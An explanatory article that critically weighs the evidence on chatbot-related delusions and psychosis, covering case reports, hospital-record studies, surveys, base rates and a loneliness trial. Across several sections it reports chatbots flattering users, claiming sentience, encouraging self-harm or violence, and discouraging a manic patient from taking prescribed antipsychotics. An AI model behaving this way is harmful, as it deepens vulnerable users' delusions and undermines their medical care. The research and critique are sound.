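First, a case can be reported as AI-related only if someone notices the patient's chatbot use. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who arrived at hospital with total insomnia, confusion and delusions of grandeur. Her parents found thousands of chatbot messages after they confiscated her phone. Doctors eventually diagnosed a first episode of bipolar disorder, and if her parents hadn't looked, they might have recorded only that.

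Someone then has to write up the case. Aquilina believes hers is the first report of its kind, and other clinical reports make similar claims. Novel cases are easier to publish, and a report of a patient whose chatbot sensibly told them to see a doctor would have little chance of publication.

Support groups also collect cases. The best known is the Human Line Project, a non-profit for people who have suffered emotional harm from AI. The Logic reports that the project's staff and volunteers search Reddit and other forums for stories of harm and send questionnaires to victims or worried friends and relatives. The project's support group vets new members because defenders of AI disrupted early versions, according to The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain*. These practices are reasonable for a support group, but they don't produce a representative sample.

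The biases from these steps multiply. Suppose a chatbot encouraged the delusion in one in ten psychotic episodes among chatbot users. If relatives or doctors are five times as likely to notice the chatbot use in those episodes as in the others, and writers are then ten times as likely to write about them, those episodes will make up about 85% of published cases.

The press selects cases in similar ways. In *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, Chung, Bernier and Hudon (2026) found 71 news articles about 36 cases. Of the 45 articles with information on legal action, 42 mentioned a lawsuit. Chung and colleagues suggest that lawsuits give journalists documents and a ready-made story, especially when someone has died. Only 4 of the 71 articles mentioned other possible explanations, and 38 gave no definite information about the person's mental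 health history.

The abstract states that suicide was the outcome in 35 of 61 "cases", or 57%, but the 61 are articles about only 36 cases, so a death that ten newspapers covered could count ten times. The researchers also searched for phrases such as "ChatGPT suicide", which would bring up suicides more readily than other outcomes.

### Nineteen users and 391,562 messages

News stories quote a few lines of a conversation, but Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) obtained whole chat histories from 19 users for *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. They used public announcements, word of mouth, journalists and the Human Line Project to recruit people who felt that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. According to The Logic, the project's founder says it referred 12 of the 19. Some participants had already appeared in prominent news stories.

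The researchers excluded logs that showed no evidence of delusions, so the presence of delusional thinking in all 19 logs is a condition of inclusion, not a finding. The word "Huge" in the title of Harrison Dupré's *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (2026) describes the number of messages better than the number of people.

A language model labelled each message, classifying 15.5% of users' messages as showing delusional thinking and 21.2% of the chatbots' messages as claiming or hinting that the chatbot was sentient. Markers of sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or flattery, appeared in over 80% of chatbot messages according to the paper's introduction, but in over 70% according to a later chart. The chart averages across users, whereas the higher figure may pool all messages, which would skew it towards heavy users.

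The model's labels are also imperfect. On a test sample, the model agreed with the majority of human raters 78% of the time. Two researchers checked all 133 messages it had labelled as violent thoughts and confirmed only 82.

Even perfectly accurate labels would not show how common the labelled behaviours are in ordinary conversations. Moore and colleagues counted a chatbot message as sycophantic if it attached grand significance to the user or their ideas (37.5% of chatbot messages) or summed up what the user had just said to signal understanding (36.3%). Someone planning a new kitchen probably gets many such summaries too. The researchers note that several of their labels can apply to conversations without delusions, and that the labels shouldn't be used to distinguish those conversations from delusional ones.

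A comparison group of heavy users who stayed well would help a great deal. Suppose there are 100,000 heavy users, of whom 100 develop delusions, and the chatbot had told 95 of those 100 that it was sentient. What this means depends on everyone else:

| Share of unaffected heavy users whose chatbot claimed sentience | Delusions among all users who saw such claims | Delusions among users who didn't | Risk ratio |
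|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1 in 420 | 1 in 12,000 | 28 |
| 95% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 |
| 99% | 1 in 1,040 | 1 in 200 | 0.19 |

Depending on the percentages in the first column, the same 95 out of 100 could make a chatbot's claims of sentience look dangerous, irrelevant or even protective. The 19 logs can provide a figure like the 95 but not those percentages, which a case-control study would estimate. Even a high risk ratio would not show whether the chatbot influenced the user or the user influenced the chatbot, because people with delusions may prompt chatbots to make such claims.

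Comparisons within the logs are more informative, but they have the same problem. After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the conversation continued for more than twice as long as it did after other messages. The abstract says that such topics "could promote or result from user over-engagement", while the conclusion says they "promoted extremely long conversations". The abstract's wording is better because a user who is already infatuated will both write love messages and keep chatting.

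The study provides stronger evidence about what the chatbots wrote. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages, and the chatbot encouraged or facilitated self-harm after 9.9% of them. It encouraged violence after a third of the 82 messages about violent thoughts. (One sentence in the paper gives 17%, which appears to be the rate at which the chatbot discouraged violence.) We don't need a comparison group to know that the chatbots sent such replies and shouldn't have. But the percentages describe only these 19 people's conversations, so we can't infer much from them about how often chatbots fail other users in crisis.

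### One pool of cases, several papers

Further research has used the same logs. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tests how newer models respond to 589 excerpts from 18 users' conversations. The excerpts come from the same 391,562 messages, so the study adds no new evidence that people develop delusions. Moore's team also interviewed many of the 19 participants for another paper.

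*DelusionEval* has its own selection effect, because the researchers chose excerpts in which the original chatbot had behaved badly. In these excerpts, 86.2% of the original replies showed delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a delusion or claiming to be sentient. When the researchers gave the excerpts to GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies, the figure fell to 50.3%. Moore and colleagues expected this drop, which is another example of regression to the mean.

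Comparing newer models with the original replies therefore exaggerates progress. GPT-5.4 scored 15.6%, 71 percentage points better than the original replies but only 35 points better than GPT-4o's second attempt. The second comparison is much fairer because both models responded to the same excerpts.

The researchers also found that longer conversations can make a model less safe. When they added 350 earlier messages to the excerpts, failures to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Part of this rise could come from selection, because only the longest conversations have 350 earlier messages to add.

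When papers share cases, readers can mistake a repeated finding for independent confirmation. In a *Lancet Psychiatry* paper on 20 cases from news reports, Hamilton Morrin and others identified themes such as spiritual awakening, AI sentience and romantic attachment. A later review, *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, took its four recurring themes from the same list of cases, so a theme that appears in both papers should be counted only once.

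News stories can also gain authority as they pass from paper to paper. The German article *KI-assoziierte Psychose* ("AI-associated psychosis"; Augustin, 2025) retells a *Wall Street Journal* story about a 56-year-old man from Connecticut and names the newspaper as its source. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin, 2026) includes the same man as "Case 5", labelled a "case-based clinical report".

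That synthesis counts 35 sources as "reported instances" in which psychotic symptoms began or worsened around the time of AI use. A table gives each source a case number, and the text then refers to "35 clinical cases". Only about ten of the sources describe particular people or incidents of harm. The others include a 2023 commentary that predicted such delusions (Case 17), a review of 60 studies of ChatGPT (Case 14), a source whose three patients are simulated (Case 15), and a 2005 experiment about relationships with computers (Case 34).

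The table does label each type of source, and Abesadze and colleagues write that they don't treat hypotheses as direct clinical evidence. Anyone who reads only the abstract will miss this. The numbering can also make the evidence look smaller than it is, because three groups each count as a single case: Moore's 19 users, 38 psychiatric patients, and the 36 cases from the press. Nine of the sources describe up to 101 patients or users, not all of whom had delusions. The total could be lower, since some of Moore's users had been in the news and may be among the 36 press cases.

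### Two patients in detail

Clinical reports can reveal circumstances that news stories leave out. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old medical professional with depression, anxiety and ADHD but no history of psychosis. After sleeping very little while on call, she started using ChatGPT and tried to find out whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left an AI version of himself. During another sleepless night, she urged the chatbot to use "magical realism energy". It warned her that it could never replace her brother, but it also wrote about "digital resurrection tools" and assured her that she wasn't crazy. She was in a psychiatric hospital several hours later.

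She recovered, went back to ChatGPT and fell ill again three months later. Doctors who suspect that a drug is causing a reaction look for this kind of sequence. If the reaction stops when the patient stops taking the drug and returns when they start again, the drug becomes a much stronger suspect. But this only works if nothing else changes, and here almost everything did:

| Possible influence | First episode | Recovery in hospital | Relapse |
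|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep | Severe loss | Medication for sleep as needed | Loss during air travel |
| ADHD stimulant | Taking it | Paused | Taking it again |
| Antidepressant | Taking it | Dose reduced | Taking it again |
| Antipsychotic | None | Taking it | Stopped |
| ChatGPT | Immersive use, with encouragement | Apparently paused | Use resumed, with little encouragement |

Pierre and colleagues concluded from the patient's first chat logs that the chatbot had "clearly played a facilitating or mediating role" in the formation of her delusions. They think her relapse is evidence against such a role, because those delusions arose largely without ChatGPT's encouragement. By then she was using GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate".

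Summaries of the case can easily leave out the stimulant and the lost sleep. In *Characterizing the spiral*, Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026) mention neither when they write that the case "demonstrates relapse upon re-engagement with chatbot after cessation of antipsychotics". A psychiatrist who was not involved in the case told Live Science that the chatbot was unlikely to be the sole cause.

Karthik Sarma, one of the woman's doctors, describes three possibilities in an article from his university, UCSF (2026). Heavy chatbot use might be a symptom of psychosis, it might bring on psychosis in someone who would otherwise have stayed well, or it might worsen an illness that was already developing. Sarma compares the first possibility to a patient becoming manic who takes a lot of showers, which don't cause the mania.

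The second report has an even stronger alternative explanation, which is drug use. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties with no psychiatric history who took psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at a recreational event. He then slept about five hours in six nights and talked at length with ChatGPT, which told him that his brain was "finally unboxed" and that he might be "a prototype for what's next".

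Shah and Morrin consider the drugs the more likely cause and call any contribution from the chatbot speculative. The man's recovery doesn't show which was responsible, because hospital staff gave him an antipsychotic and sleeping pills, restricted his chatbot use and kept him away from drugs, all at around the same time. He continued to improve after he stopped the antipsychotic, but by then he was sleeping normally, avoiding psychedelics and using chatbots less. Nobody knows whether he would have relapsed if he had gone back to ChatGPT but not to drugs.

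The report gives stronger evidence that ChatGPT interfered with his treatment than that it caused his mania, a claim that rests mainly on timing. The transcript shows that ChatGPT discouraged him from taking the antipsychotic that the emergency department had prescribed. He declined the drug and told staff that advice from a chatbot had influenced his decision. He might have refused anyway, as manic patients who feel wonderful often do.

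Sleep loss complicates both cases, as well as Aquilina's. It may be a confounder, because it can contribute to psychosis and also give people more hours in which to chat. It may also be part of how chatbots do harm. The 13-year-old recalled staying up for five hours at night to talk to her chatbot. If chatbots keep people awake and lack of sleep makes them ill, treating sleep loss purely as a rival explanation would understate the harm chatbots do. Mania also causes insomnia, so sleep loss could be a cause of the illness, a consequence of it, or both.

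A single case can sometimes come close to proving a cause. Abesadze and colleagues list the case of a 60-year-old man who replaced table salt with sodium bromide after getting misinformation from a chatbot, and developed paranoia and hallucinations from bromide poisoning. Hardly anyone gets bromide poisoning without an unusual source of bromide, so the chain of events is easy to follow. Delusions after sleepless nights, stimulants or psilocybin have plenty of explanations other than a chatbot, and people had them long before chatbots existed.

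### What drug regulators do with such reports

Drug regulators have long collected similar evidence through spontaneous reports, which doctors and patients send in when they suspect a side effect. If several people report an unusual reaction to a new drug, regulators treat this as a signal, meaning a reason to investigate. As with volunteered reports about chatbots, they can't calculate a risk from the reports alone, because the reports don't show how many people used the product.

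Regulators can still check whether a reaction is unusually prominent among the reports for one drug. A common measure is:

**Proportional reporting ratio = share of the drug's reports that mention the reaction ÷ share of other drugs' reports that mention it**

If 40 of 200 reports about a drug mention psychosis (20%), compared with 2% of the reports about other drugs, the ratio is 10. That would be a good reason to look closer. If a television programme about the drug then prompts another 200 people to report psychosis, the share rises to 240 of 400 (60%) and the ratio to 30, although the drug is no more dangerous than before.

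The collections of chatbot cases don't allow even this comparison, because they contain only suspected harms from AI. Publicity also affects these collections, because a news story can lead families to check a relative's phone, doctors to ask about chatbots and affected people to find a support group. The Logic reported that the Human Line Project had documented more than 240 cases and described them as a snapshot of a far larger crisis. Its evidence for the larger crisis was OpenAI's weekly estimates, which include people whose illness had nothing to do with a chatbot.

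Moore and colleagues want AI companies to share anonymised data on harmful incidents with independent researchers, including borderline cases in which nobody reported harm. These data would clearly be better than volunteered logs. Companies also know how many people use their chatbots, so they could provide the denominator that case reports lack. UCSF and Stanford have planned a study that compares psychiatric patients' chat logs with their treatment records. It could show whether a patient's chatbot use changed before or after their symptoms did, but it can't show how many users stay well because it samples only patients.

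### Why case reports still matter

People who take these reports seriously can reasonably answer much of this criticism by saying that they aren't trying to estimate a risk. Abesadze and colleagues defend case reports as an early way to spot safety problems with a fast-moving technology. Waiting for large studies could take years, while hundreds of millions of people use chatbots.

As with testimonials, a few authentic accounts are enough to show that something happens. Shah and Morrin obtained the transcript in which ChatGPT told a manic patient he wasn't ill, so we know this has happened. By the same standard, Moore's logs show that chatbots sometimes respond well, even in a sample of conversations that went badly. They discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help after 56% of the messages about suicide or self-harm.

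Case reports can also suggest how harm might come about. Augustin and colleagues propose an "amplification spiral", in which a chatbot mirrors the user's language, builds on the user's personal history and beliefs, and validates ideas without testing them against reality. They point out that people have long had delusions about radio and television, but those devices couldn't help construct a delusion. In one case reported in the press, a user asked ChatGPT to look for hidden messages in a receipt for Chinese food, and its reply listed purported references to his mother, intelligence agencies and a demonic sigil. The spiral is still a hypothesis, as they acknowledge, but researchers can test parts of it. *DelusionEval* tests how models respond to delusional users, though not whether those responses make anyone's condition worse.

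How much precaution the reports justify depends on its drawbacks. Shah and Morrin recommend that doctors consider asking patients about their chatbot use, which takes a minute or two and could reveal why someone is refusing medication. Training chatbots not to talk psychotic patients out of treatment would also inconvenience other users very little. Moore and colleagues go further and recommend that general-purpose chatbots stop expressing romantic or platonic interest in users. That would take away something many people seem to enjoy, and we can't estimate from 19 logs how many delusions it would prevent.

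## How common is AI-related delusion?

Case reports lack a denominator, so they don't show how often chatbot users develop delusions. Several researchers have tried to supply one from hospital records, surveys of clinicians and a poll of blog readers.

### Thirty-eight patients in Denmark

Researchers in Denmark searched the notes of 53,974 psychiatric patients for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 likely misspellings. Their study appeared in *Acta Psychiatrica Scandinavica*, and Aarhus University's *New research* summarises it. Staff wrote over 10 million notes about these patients between September 2022 and June 2025, but only 181, from the records of 126 patients, contained any of the terms. Two researchers read these notes and judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 of the 126 patients. The possible harms included delusions in 11 cases, suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six, and an eating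 disorder in five.

These 38 people are 0.07% of all the patients but 30% of those whose notes mention a chatbot. For delusions alone, the figures are 0.02% and 9%. Neither denominator gives the risk for a patient who uses chatbots. The larger one includes people who never used a chatbot, and ChatGPT didn't exist for the first three months of the study. Patients in this larger group also count as unharmed if nobody recorded the harm. The smaller denominator leaves out most ordinary users, because staff did not routinely ask about chatbots and had little reason to record uses such as finding recipes, which patients had little reason to mention.

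The 38 may also include people whom chatbots didn't harm. The researchers counted a case if chatbot use "potentially" contributed to symptoms, so they could have counted someone who would have had the same delusions anyway. They state that the notes are not evidence of a causal effect and don't show how often harm occurs.

The notes also describe 32 patients who used chatbots in seemingly constructive ways, for example to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely. We can't conclude from these counts that harm and benefit are about equally common. Psychiatrists write notes mainly about problems, which makes harm more likely to be recorded. But patients may find it easier to mention benefits, such as ChatGPT's company, than to say that it has confirmed a conspiracy against them.

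### What happens when a clinic asks everyone

*Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* (Diel, Weber and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of adults with a mental health diagnosis who first visited a psychotherapy clinic at a German university hospital between October 2025 and March 2026. Of the 812 who answered the question, 245 (30%) had consulted a chatbot about their mental health. Another 236 skipped it, so the share among all the patients would be 23% if none of those 236 had consulted a chatbot and 46% if all of them had.

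Even the lower bound is 100 times the share of Danish patients whose notes mentioned a chatbot (0.2%). Part of this gap must reflect a real difference in chatbot use, since the German answers are more recent and the two services treat different people. But a gap this large is hard to explain unless the Danish notes omitted most chatbot use.

If 30% of the Danish patients had used a chatbot, that would be about 16,200 people, and the 38 cases would be 0.23% of them. If staff had also recorded only one in ten harmful cases, the true figure would be 2.3%. Nobody knows how many harmful cases staff missed, so we can't tell from the notes which figure is closer to the truth.

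The German clinic also asked about using chatbots in a personal crisis. Of the 197 users who answered, 121 had done so, and 82 of those (68%) found the chatbot unhelpful. Loyal Replika users give more positive accounts, perhaps because the clinic also heard from people who had tried a chatbot once and given up. However, the clinic's results could understate how useful chatbots are, because people who recovered with a chatbot's help may never have needed the clinic.

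The study can't show how common AI-related delusions are, because only five of the patients had a psychotic disorder. To find out, a clinic that treats psychosis would have to ask all its patients the same questions.

### First episodes at Vanderbilt

Bergson and colleagues searched the records of 215,712 people who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee between December 2022 and April 2026. They looked for notes with AI-related keywords and kept only patients with a psychotic disorder, which left 73. In 28 of them (0.013% of the 215,712), they judged that chatbot use had worsened psychosis. Another 17 had used chatbots for neutral purposes, and 28 had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use.

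The 28 cases come only from people with a psychotic disorder, whereas the denominator includes everyone in mental health care. If 5% of the patients had a psychotic disorder, the 28 cases would be 0.26% of that group. The notes also seem to miss a lot of chatbot use, since they record only 17 neutral users, and many more patients with psychosis must have used a chatbot during those three years.

Of the 28, 17 (61%) were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of the 17 neutral users (18%) and 8 of the 28 people with delusions about AI (29%). Bergson and colleagues suggest that people are especially vulnerable early in the illness. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, told Psychiatric News that such patients are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them (*AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode*, 2026). That is plausible, but the questions clinicians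 ask could produce the same pattern.

When someone has a first episode of psychosis, clinicians need to find out what has changed, and may ask about drugs, sleep and recent obsessions. When someone with long-standing schizophrenia relapses, they may first check whether the patient has stopped taking medication, so they may be less likely to learn about chatbot use. Suppose a hospital treats 1,000 first episodes and 3,000 later ones, and chatbots worsen 2% of each, or 20 first episodes and 60 later ones. If staff record half of the 20 but only a tenth of the 60, the notes will contain 10 first episodes and 6 later ones. First episodes would then make up 63% of the recorded cases but only 25% of the real ones.

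The neutral users are a partial check on this explanation. If clinicians simply asked more about chatbots during first episodes, they should have found more neutral use there too. But they may not record that a newly psychotic patient also uses ChatGPT for recipes. Such details could easily come up over years of routine appointments with patients who are past their first episode.

Age may explain part of the difference between patients with AI psychosis and those who had delusions about AI without documented chatbot use. The median age was 27.5 in the first group and 36.5 in the second. Young people are more likely to be in a first episode, and probably also more likely to use chatbots. The neutral users had a median age of 29, so age can't explain much of the difference between them and the patients with AI psychosis.

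A first psychotic episode also doesn't mean that a patient was previously healthy. Sixteen of the 28 patients had been in a psychiatric hospital before, but only 11 had had an earlier psychotic episode. At least five of the 17 first-episode patients had therefore been hospitalized already, presumably for other conditions. By the same arithmetic, at least 14 of the 17 had taken psychiatric medication. The researchers judged that a chatbot had set off new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three of the 28 cases, and that it had worsened existing symptoms in 18.

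The number of cases a hospital finds may depend on a few attentive clinicians. Psychiatric News reports that the study began after Vanderbilt's clinicians noticed more patients with AI-related delusions. One psychologist there described seven such patients in one year, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* (2026). If all seven were among the 28 cases at this large medical centre, one psychologist's patients would make up a quarter of the total.

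Clinicians often fail to ask even about psychosis itself. *Documentation of Psychosis Risk Screening in Same-Day Adolescent Behavioural Health Consultations* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) found direct questions about it in only 14% of consultations, although the note template included them. Clinicians who did ask discovered concerns about psychosis in three patients who had no earlier record of them.

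### Do the estimates agree?

As mentioned earlier, the agreement that Bergson and colleagues see between their 0.013% and OpenAI's weekly estimates is a coincidence. The two estimates, like the Danish one, also differ in how cases came to light and what counted as a case:

| | Danish records | Vanderbilt records | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denominator | Psychiatric patients | Patients in mental health care | ChatGPT users |
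| Period | 33 months | 40 months | One week |
| How cases came to light | Staff mentioned a chatbot in their notes | Staff mentioned AI in their notes | Automated analysis of conversations |
| What counted | Delusions to which chatbot use may have contributed | Psychosis that chatbot use worsened | Possible signs of psychosis or mania, whatever the cause |
| Result | 0.020% | 0.013% | 0.07% |

If every Vanderbilt patient used ChatGPT and was no more prone to psychosis than the average user, OpenAI's figure would imply about 150 people with possible signs in any one week. Psychiatric patients are surely more prone to it than average. Finding 28 in 40 months neither confirms nor contradicts OpenAI's estimate, because clinicians know only what patients or their relatives tell them.

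The period is easy to lose when people repeat such figures. Becker's Behavioral Health, for example, gives OpenAI's 0.07% as a monthly share.

The Danish and Vanderbilt figures are more comparable, and they are fairly close. But both depend on what clinicians chose to write down, so both could be far too low even though they are similar.

### Asking people about their friends

For his 2025 Astral Codex Ten post *In Search Of AI Psychosis*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander asked his readers whether anyone close to them had shown signs of AI psychosis. "Close" meant themselves, their family, their co-workers and their 100 closest friends. He didn't reveal the topic in advance, so people with a story to tell had no special reason to take part. The 4,156 respondents reported 77 cases. Alexander assumed that each respondent was close to 150 people, or 623,400 in total, which gives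 about one case per 8,000. Because chatbots had been popular for only about a year, he treated this as a yearly rate and rounded it to 1 in 10,000.

This method can count people who would never answer a survey about their own delusions. Alexander tested it by asking how many people close to the respondents were named Michael or had an identical twin, and the answers roughly matched the known rates.

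But people know their friends' names and may not notice their friends' delusions. If respondents would notice a delusion in only 30 of their 150 contacts, the same 77 cases would imply a rate of 1 in 1,600. The method also gives sociable people more chances to be counted, since someone close to ten respondents can be reported ten times, and it may miss people who have withdrawn from everyone to talk to a chatbot.

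Other problems could make the rate too high. Alexander sorted the 66 cases with clear enough descriptions:

| Respondent's description | Cases |
|---|---|
| Already had a psychotic illness | 19 |
| Had major risk factors, such as drug use or an obsession with conspiracy theories | 19 |
| No known risk factors, and developed odd ideas but not psychosis | 16 |
| No known risk factors, and became psychotic | 6 |
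| Not really psychotic, for example treated AI as a romantic partner | 6 |

Counting only people who became psychotic without known risk factors, Alexander estimates about 1 case per 100,000 people a year. The estimate rests on six cases, so the true rate could be a third as high or twice as high from sampling error alone. Respondents may also not have known about a friend's earlier illness. Blog readers and their friends probably differ from the general population, though Alexander notes that the direction is unclear. He offers his numbers only as order-of-magnitude estimates, and the survey is useful for that.

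### Asking clinicians

Clinicians see people in crisis whom a reader survey might miss. More than 100 therapists and psychiatrists told the *New York Times* about their experiences with patients' chatbot use for a January 2026 article. Becker's Behavioral Health describes these experiences as overwhelmingly negative. But clinicians with a dramatic case have more reason to respond to a journalist than those with nothing to report, and the number of responses means little unless we know how many clinicians saw the request.

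In one year, a forensic psychiatrist evaluated about 30 people charged with violent felonies, two of whom had delusional thinking that chatbot use had intensified. That is about 7%, but everyone in the group had already been arrested, charged and referred for psychiatric evaluation.

The Society of Digital Psychiatry asked its members whether they had treated any cases in which AI influenced a patient's beliefs or symptoms, and 31 of the 93 respondents were counted as answering yes. But JMIR Publications' *The Society of Digital Psychiatry AI Psychosis Survey Results* describes the 31 as having encountered, either directly or through a close colleague, someone who used AI "for mental-health purposes". That category is much broader, so it is unclear how many had treated such a case themselves. Members also chose whether to take part, and people who join a society for digital psychiatry are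 probably more alert to such cases than other clinicians.

The American Psychological Association invited a random sample of licensed US psychologists to take a survey in April 2026, but the respondents were still self-selected, since only 1,242 people (about 6%) replied. The medical information service epocrates reports that, among clinicians who described patients' chatbot use, 15% mentioned distorted thinking or delusions and 68% said patients felt supported or validated.

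The percentage of clinicians who have seen a patient with an AI-related delusion is much higher than the percentage of patients who have one, because each clinician sees many patients. If every psychologist had 100 patients and 1 in 600 patients had such a delusion, about 15% of psychologists would have at least one patient with one.

### How many cases would coincidence produce?

Some chatbot users would become psychotic even if chatbots had no effect on anyone. The base rate comes from Jongsma, Turner and colleagues (2019), in *International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17*, who combined studies of adults aged 18 to 64. Each year, about 26.6 in 100,000 people developed a psychotic disorder for the first time (95% confidence interval 22.0 to 31.7). Then:

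**Expected first episodes = number of users × yearly incidence**

At this rate, a billion users would have 266,000 first episodes a year, or about 5,100 a week. If only one in 100 of these people had long conversations with a chatbot about their new beliefs, that would be 2,660 cases a year. Relatives could find thousands of alarming messages on each person's phone, and the chatbot might have agreed with every delusion. Support groups and newspapers have collected a few hundred cases, and that many could easily occur even if chatbots caused none of the episodes.

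The calculation is rough. Most of the studies came from Europe, and incidence varied greatly between places and with how researchers found cases. Studies using population registers, which cover a whole health system, found rates of non-affective psychosis (the group that includes schizophrenia) almost ten times as high as studies that counted people when they first came to a service (confidence interval about 3 to 32 times). If the method matters this much for long-established diagnoses, we should expect large disagreements about how common AI-related delusion is.

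Alexander's broader estimate of one case per 8,000 people is about 12 per 100,000, nearly half the rate of all new psychotic disorders. Many of his cases were not new or not psychotic, so this doesn't mean that AI is involved in half of first episodes. His stricter estimate of 1 per 100,000 would be about 4% of the rate of new psychotic disorders.

Psychosis that begins during chatbot use only by coincidence may be even more common among heavy users. *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* (Buck and Maheux, 2026) surveyed 952 Americans aged 18 to 25. Those whose answers to a screening questionnaire suggested a raised risk of psychosis were no more likely than others to have tried a chatbot, but they used chatbots more heavily. Among people who used one several times a day, 47% were at raised risk, compared with 26%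 of less frequent users. If raised risk meant ten times the usual chance of psychosis, the frequent users would have first episodes at about 1.6 times the rate of the others even if chatbots had no effect. Because the survey was done at a single time, it can't rule out that heavy use had raised some people's scores.

Between 13% and 31% of the users at raised risk agreed with each of the survey's statements about delusion-like experiences with AI. These percentages are much higher than those from hospital records because agreeing with a statement about paranoid thoughts, for example, falls well short of having a delusion that a doctor would diagnose.

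Base rates can't show that chatbots are harmless, though. If chatbots raised the risk of a first episode by 10%, they would cause 26,600 extra cases a year among a billion users. That would be a serious public health problem but hard to detect in national statistics. The uncertainty in the worldwide estimate alone is larger than 10%.

### The tip of the iceberg?

Søren Dinesen Østergaard, the psychiatrist who led the Danish study, told Aarhus University that far more cases have probably gone undetected, because his team could find only those that staff had described in the records. The German clinic's results support him, at least in showing that notes miss a lot of chatbot use. *The Parallel Consultation* points out that even patients who mention a chatbot may not reveal what they told it.

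Publicity could make AI-related cases seem to be multiplying even if the number of episodes stayed the same. Potentially harmful chatbot use appeared in the Danish notes more often over time, and Østergaard attributes part of the increase to greater awareness among staff. At Vanderbilt, 24 of the 28 cases (86%) came after OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model known for flattering users, in May 2024, although that time made up only 57% of the study period. GPT-4o may have been more dangerous than earlier models, but chatbots were also gaining users and stories about AI psychosis were beginning to appear in the news.

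Clinical records can omit most AI-related episodes and still overstate how many chatbots cause. Suppose 1,000 people have a psychotic episode during heavy chatbot use, and 950 of them would have had it anyway, so chatbots caused 50. If clinicians record the chatbot use in 100 cases, the records omit 90% of the episodes, but counting every recorded case as caused by a chatbot would still give twice the true number.

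The other 950 might also have been harmed. A chatbot that didn't start someone's psychosis could still make it worse or persuade them to refuse treatment. The coincidence calculation covers only new episodes, so it doesn't measure how often this happens. Østergaard's warning is mainly about such people. He considers chatbots risky for anyone with a severe mental illness, such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder, and that warning doesn't depend on whether chatbots can make a healthy person psychotic.

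More studies of patient records are coming. In *Use of artificial intelligence chatbots among South London and Maudsley service users*, Morrin plans to check how often a London mental health service's notes mention chatbots, and whether chatbot use seems linked to the onset or worsening of psychosis. The results will be much easier to interpret if clinicians start asking every patient about chatbots, including those who seem to be doing well.

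## What happens when chance decides who uses a chatbot?

The people in surveys, reviews and case reports chose for themselves whether to use a chatbot. In a randomised trial, researchers recruit people and a computer assigns each one at random, for example either to use a chatbot or to join a control group that does something else.

A coin toss is unrelated to how lonely someone is. Suppose 300 of 1,000 adults are lonely, and chatbots have no effect on anyone. If 60% of the lonely people and 20% of the others choose to use a chatbot, 180 of the 320 users are lonely (56%), compared with 120 of the 680 nonusers (18%). If researchers assign people by coin toss instead, each group will have about 500 people, about 150 of them lonely.

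Random assignment also balances differences that nobody measured, such as a recent breakup. People in both groups are equally likely to recover on their own or feel better after a bad week, so the control group shows what would have happened to the chatbot group without the chatbot. We still can't know how any one person would have fared without it, but we can estimate its average effect. Chance may leave the groups slightly unequal, but unlike selection bias, that error shrinks as a trial grows.

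### Why trials count people who ignored the instructions

In any trial, some people don't do what the researchers asked, and leaving them out of the analysis brings self-selection back. Suppose researchers tell 1,000 people to use a chatbot that has no effect, and half of them happen to be having a good month. If 80% of those having a good month keep up the daily chats, but only 40% of those having a bad one do, 400 of the 600 people who followed the instructions are doing well. The chatbot then appears to help, because that is 67%, compared with 50% in the control group.

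To avoid this, researchers compare everyone according to the group that chance put them in:

**Intention-to-treat effect = average outcome of everyone assigned to the chatbot − average outcome of everyone assigned to the control group**

The intention-to-treat effect is the effect of being asked to use a chatbot. It is usually smaller than the effect of using one, because some people in the chatbot group don't use it and some in the control group do. Suppose chatting daily makes a person lonelier by 0.2 standard deviations, and 70% of the chatbot group and 20% of the control group chat daily. The assignment then changed the behaviour of only half the people, so the intention-to-treat effect is 0.1 standard deviations.

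### A month of personal conversations

Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, report one of the largest trials of this kind. They asked French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day for 28 days with an AI tool of their choice, while a control group carried on as usual. The trial had 12,365 participants, half of whom received the instruction, according to Osmonbekov (2026) in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*.

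The chatbot group ended the month lonelier, less satisfied with their lives and more depressed in mood than the control group. They also ate more dinners alone. The dinner result is useful because a gloomy mood can affect how someone answers a question about loneliness, but is less likely to change how many dinners they remember eating alone.

The researchers set out opposing predictions in their analysis plan, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), before the conversations began. Talking to an AI might help people work through their feelings, or it might encourage rumination, dwelling on a problem without resolving it. It might also support people's relationships or partly replace them. The results fit the pessimistic predictions, although they don't show whether rumination, replacement or something else was responsible.

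The plan also made it harder for the researchers to pick convenient results. It named the intention-to-treat effect as the main result and listed five primary measures: life satisfaction, two measures of loneliness, happiness and depression. If a treatment has no effect and researchers run five independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, they have a 23% chance of at least one false alarm. The plan therefore included a correction for multiple tests. A false alarm is also unlikely to explain effects that were, in the researchers' words, "consistently adverse across outcome categories".

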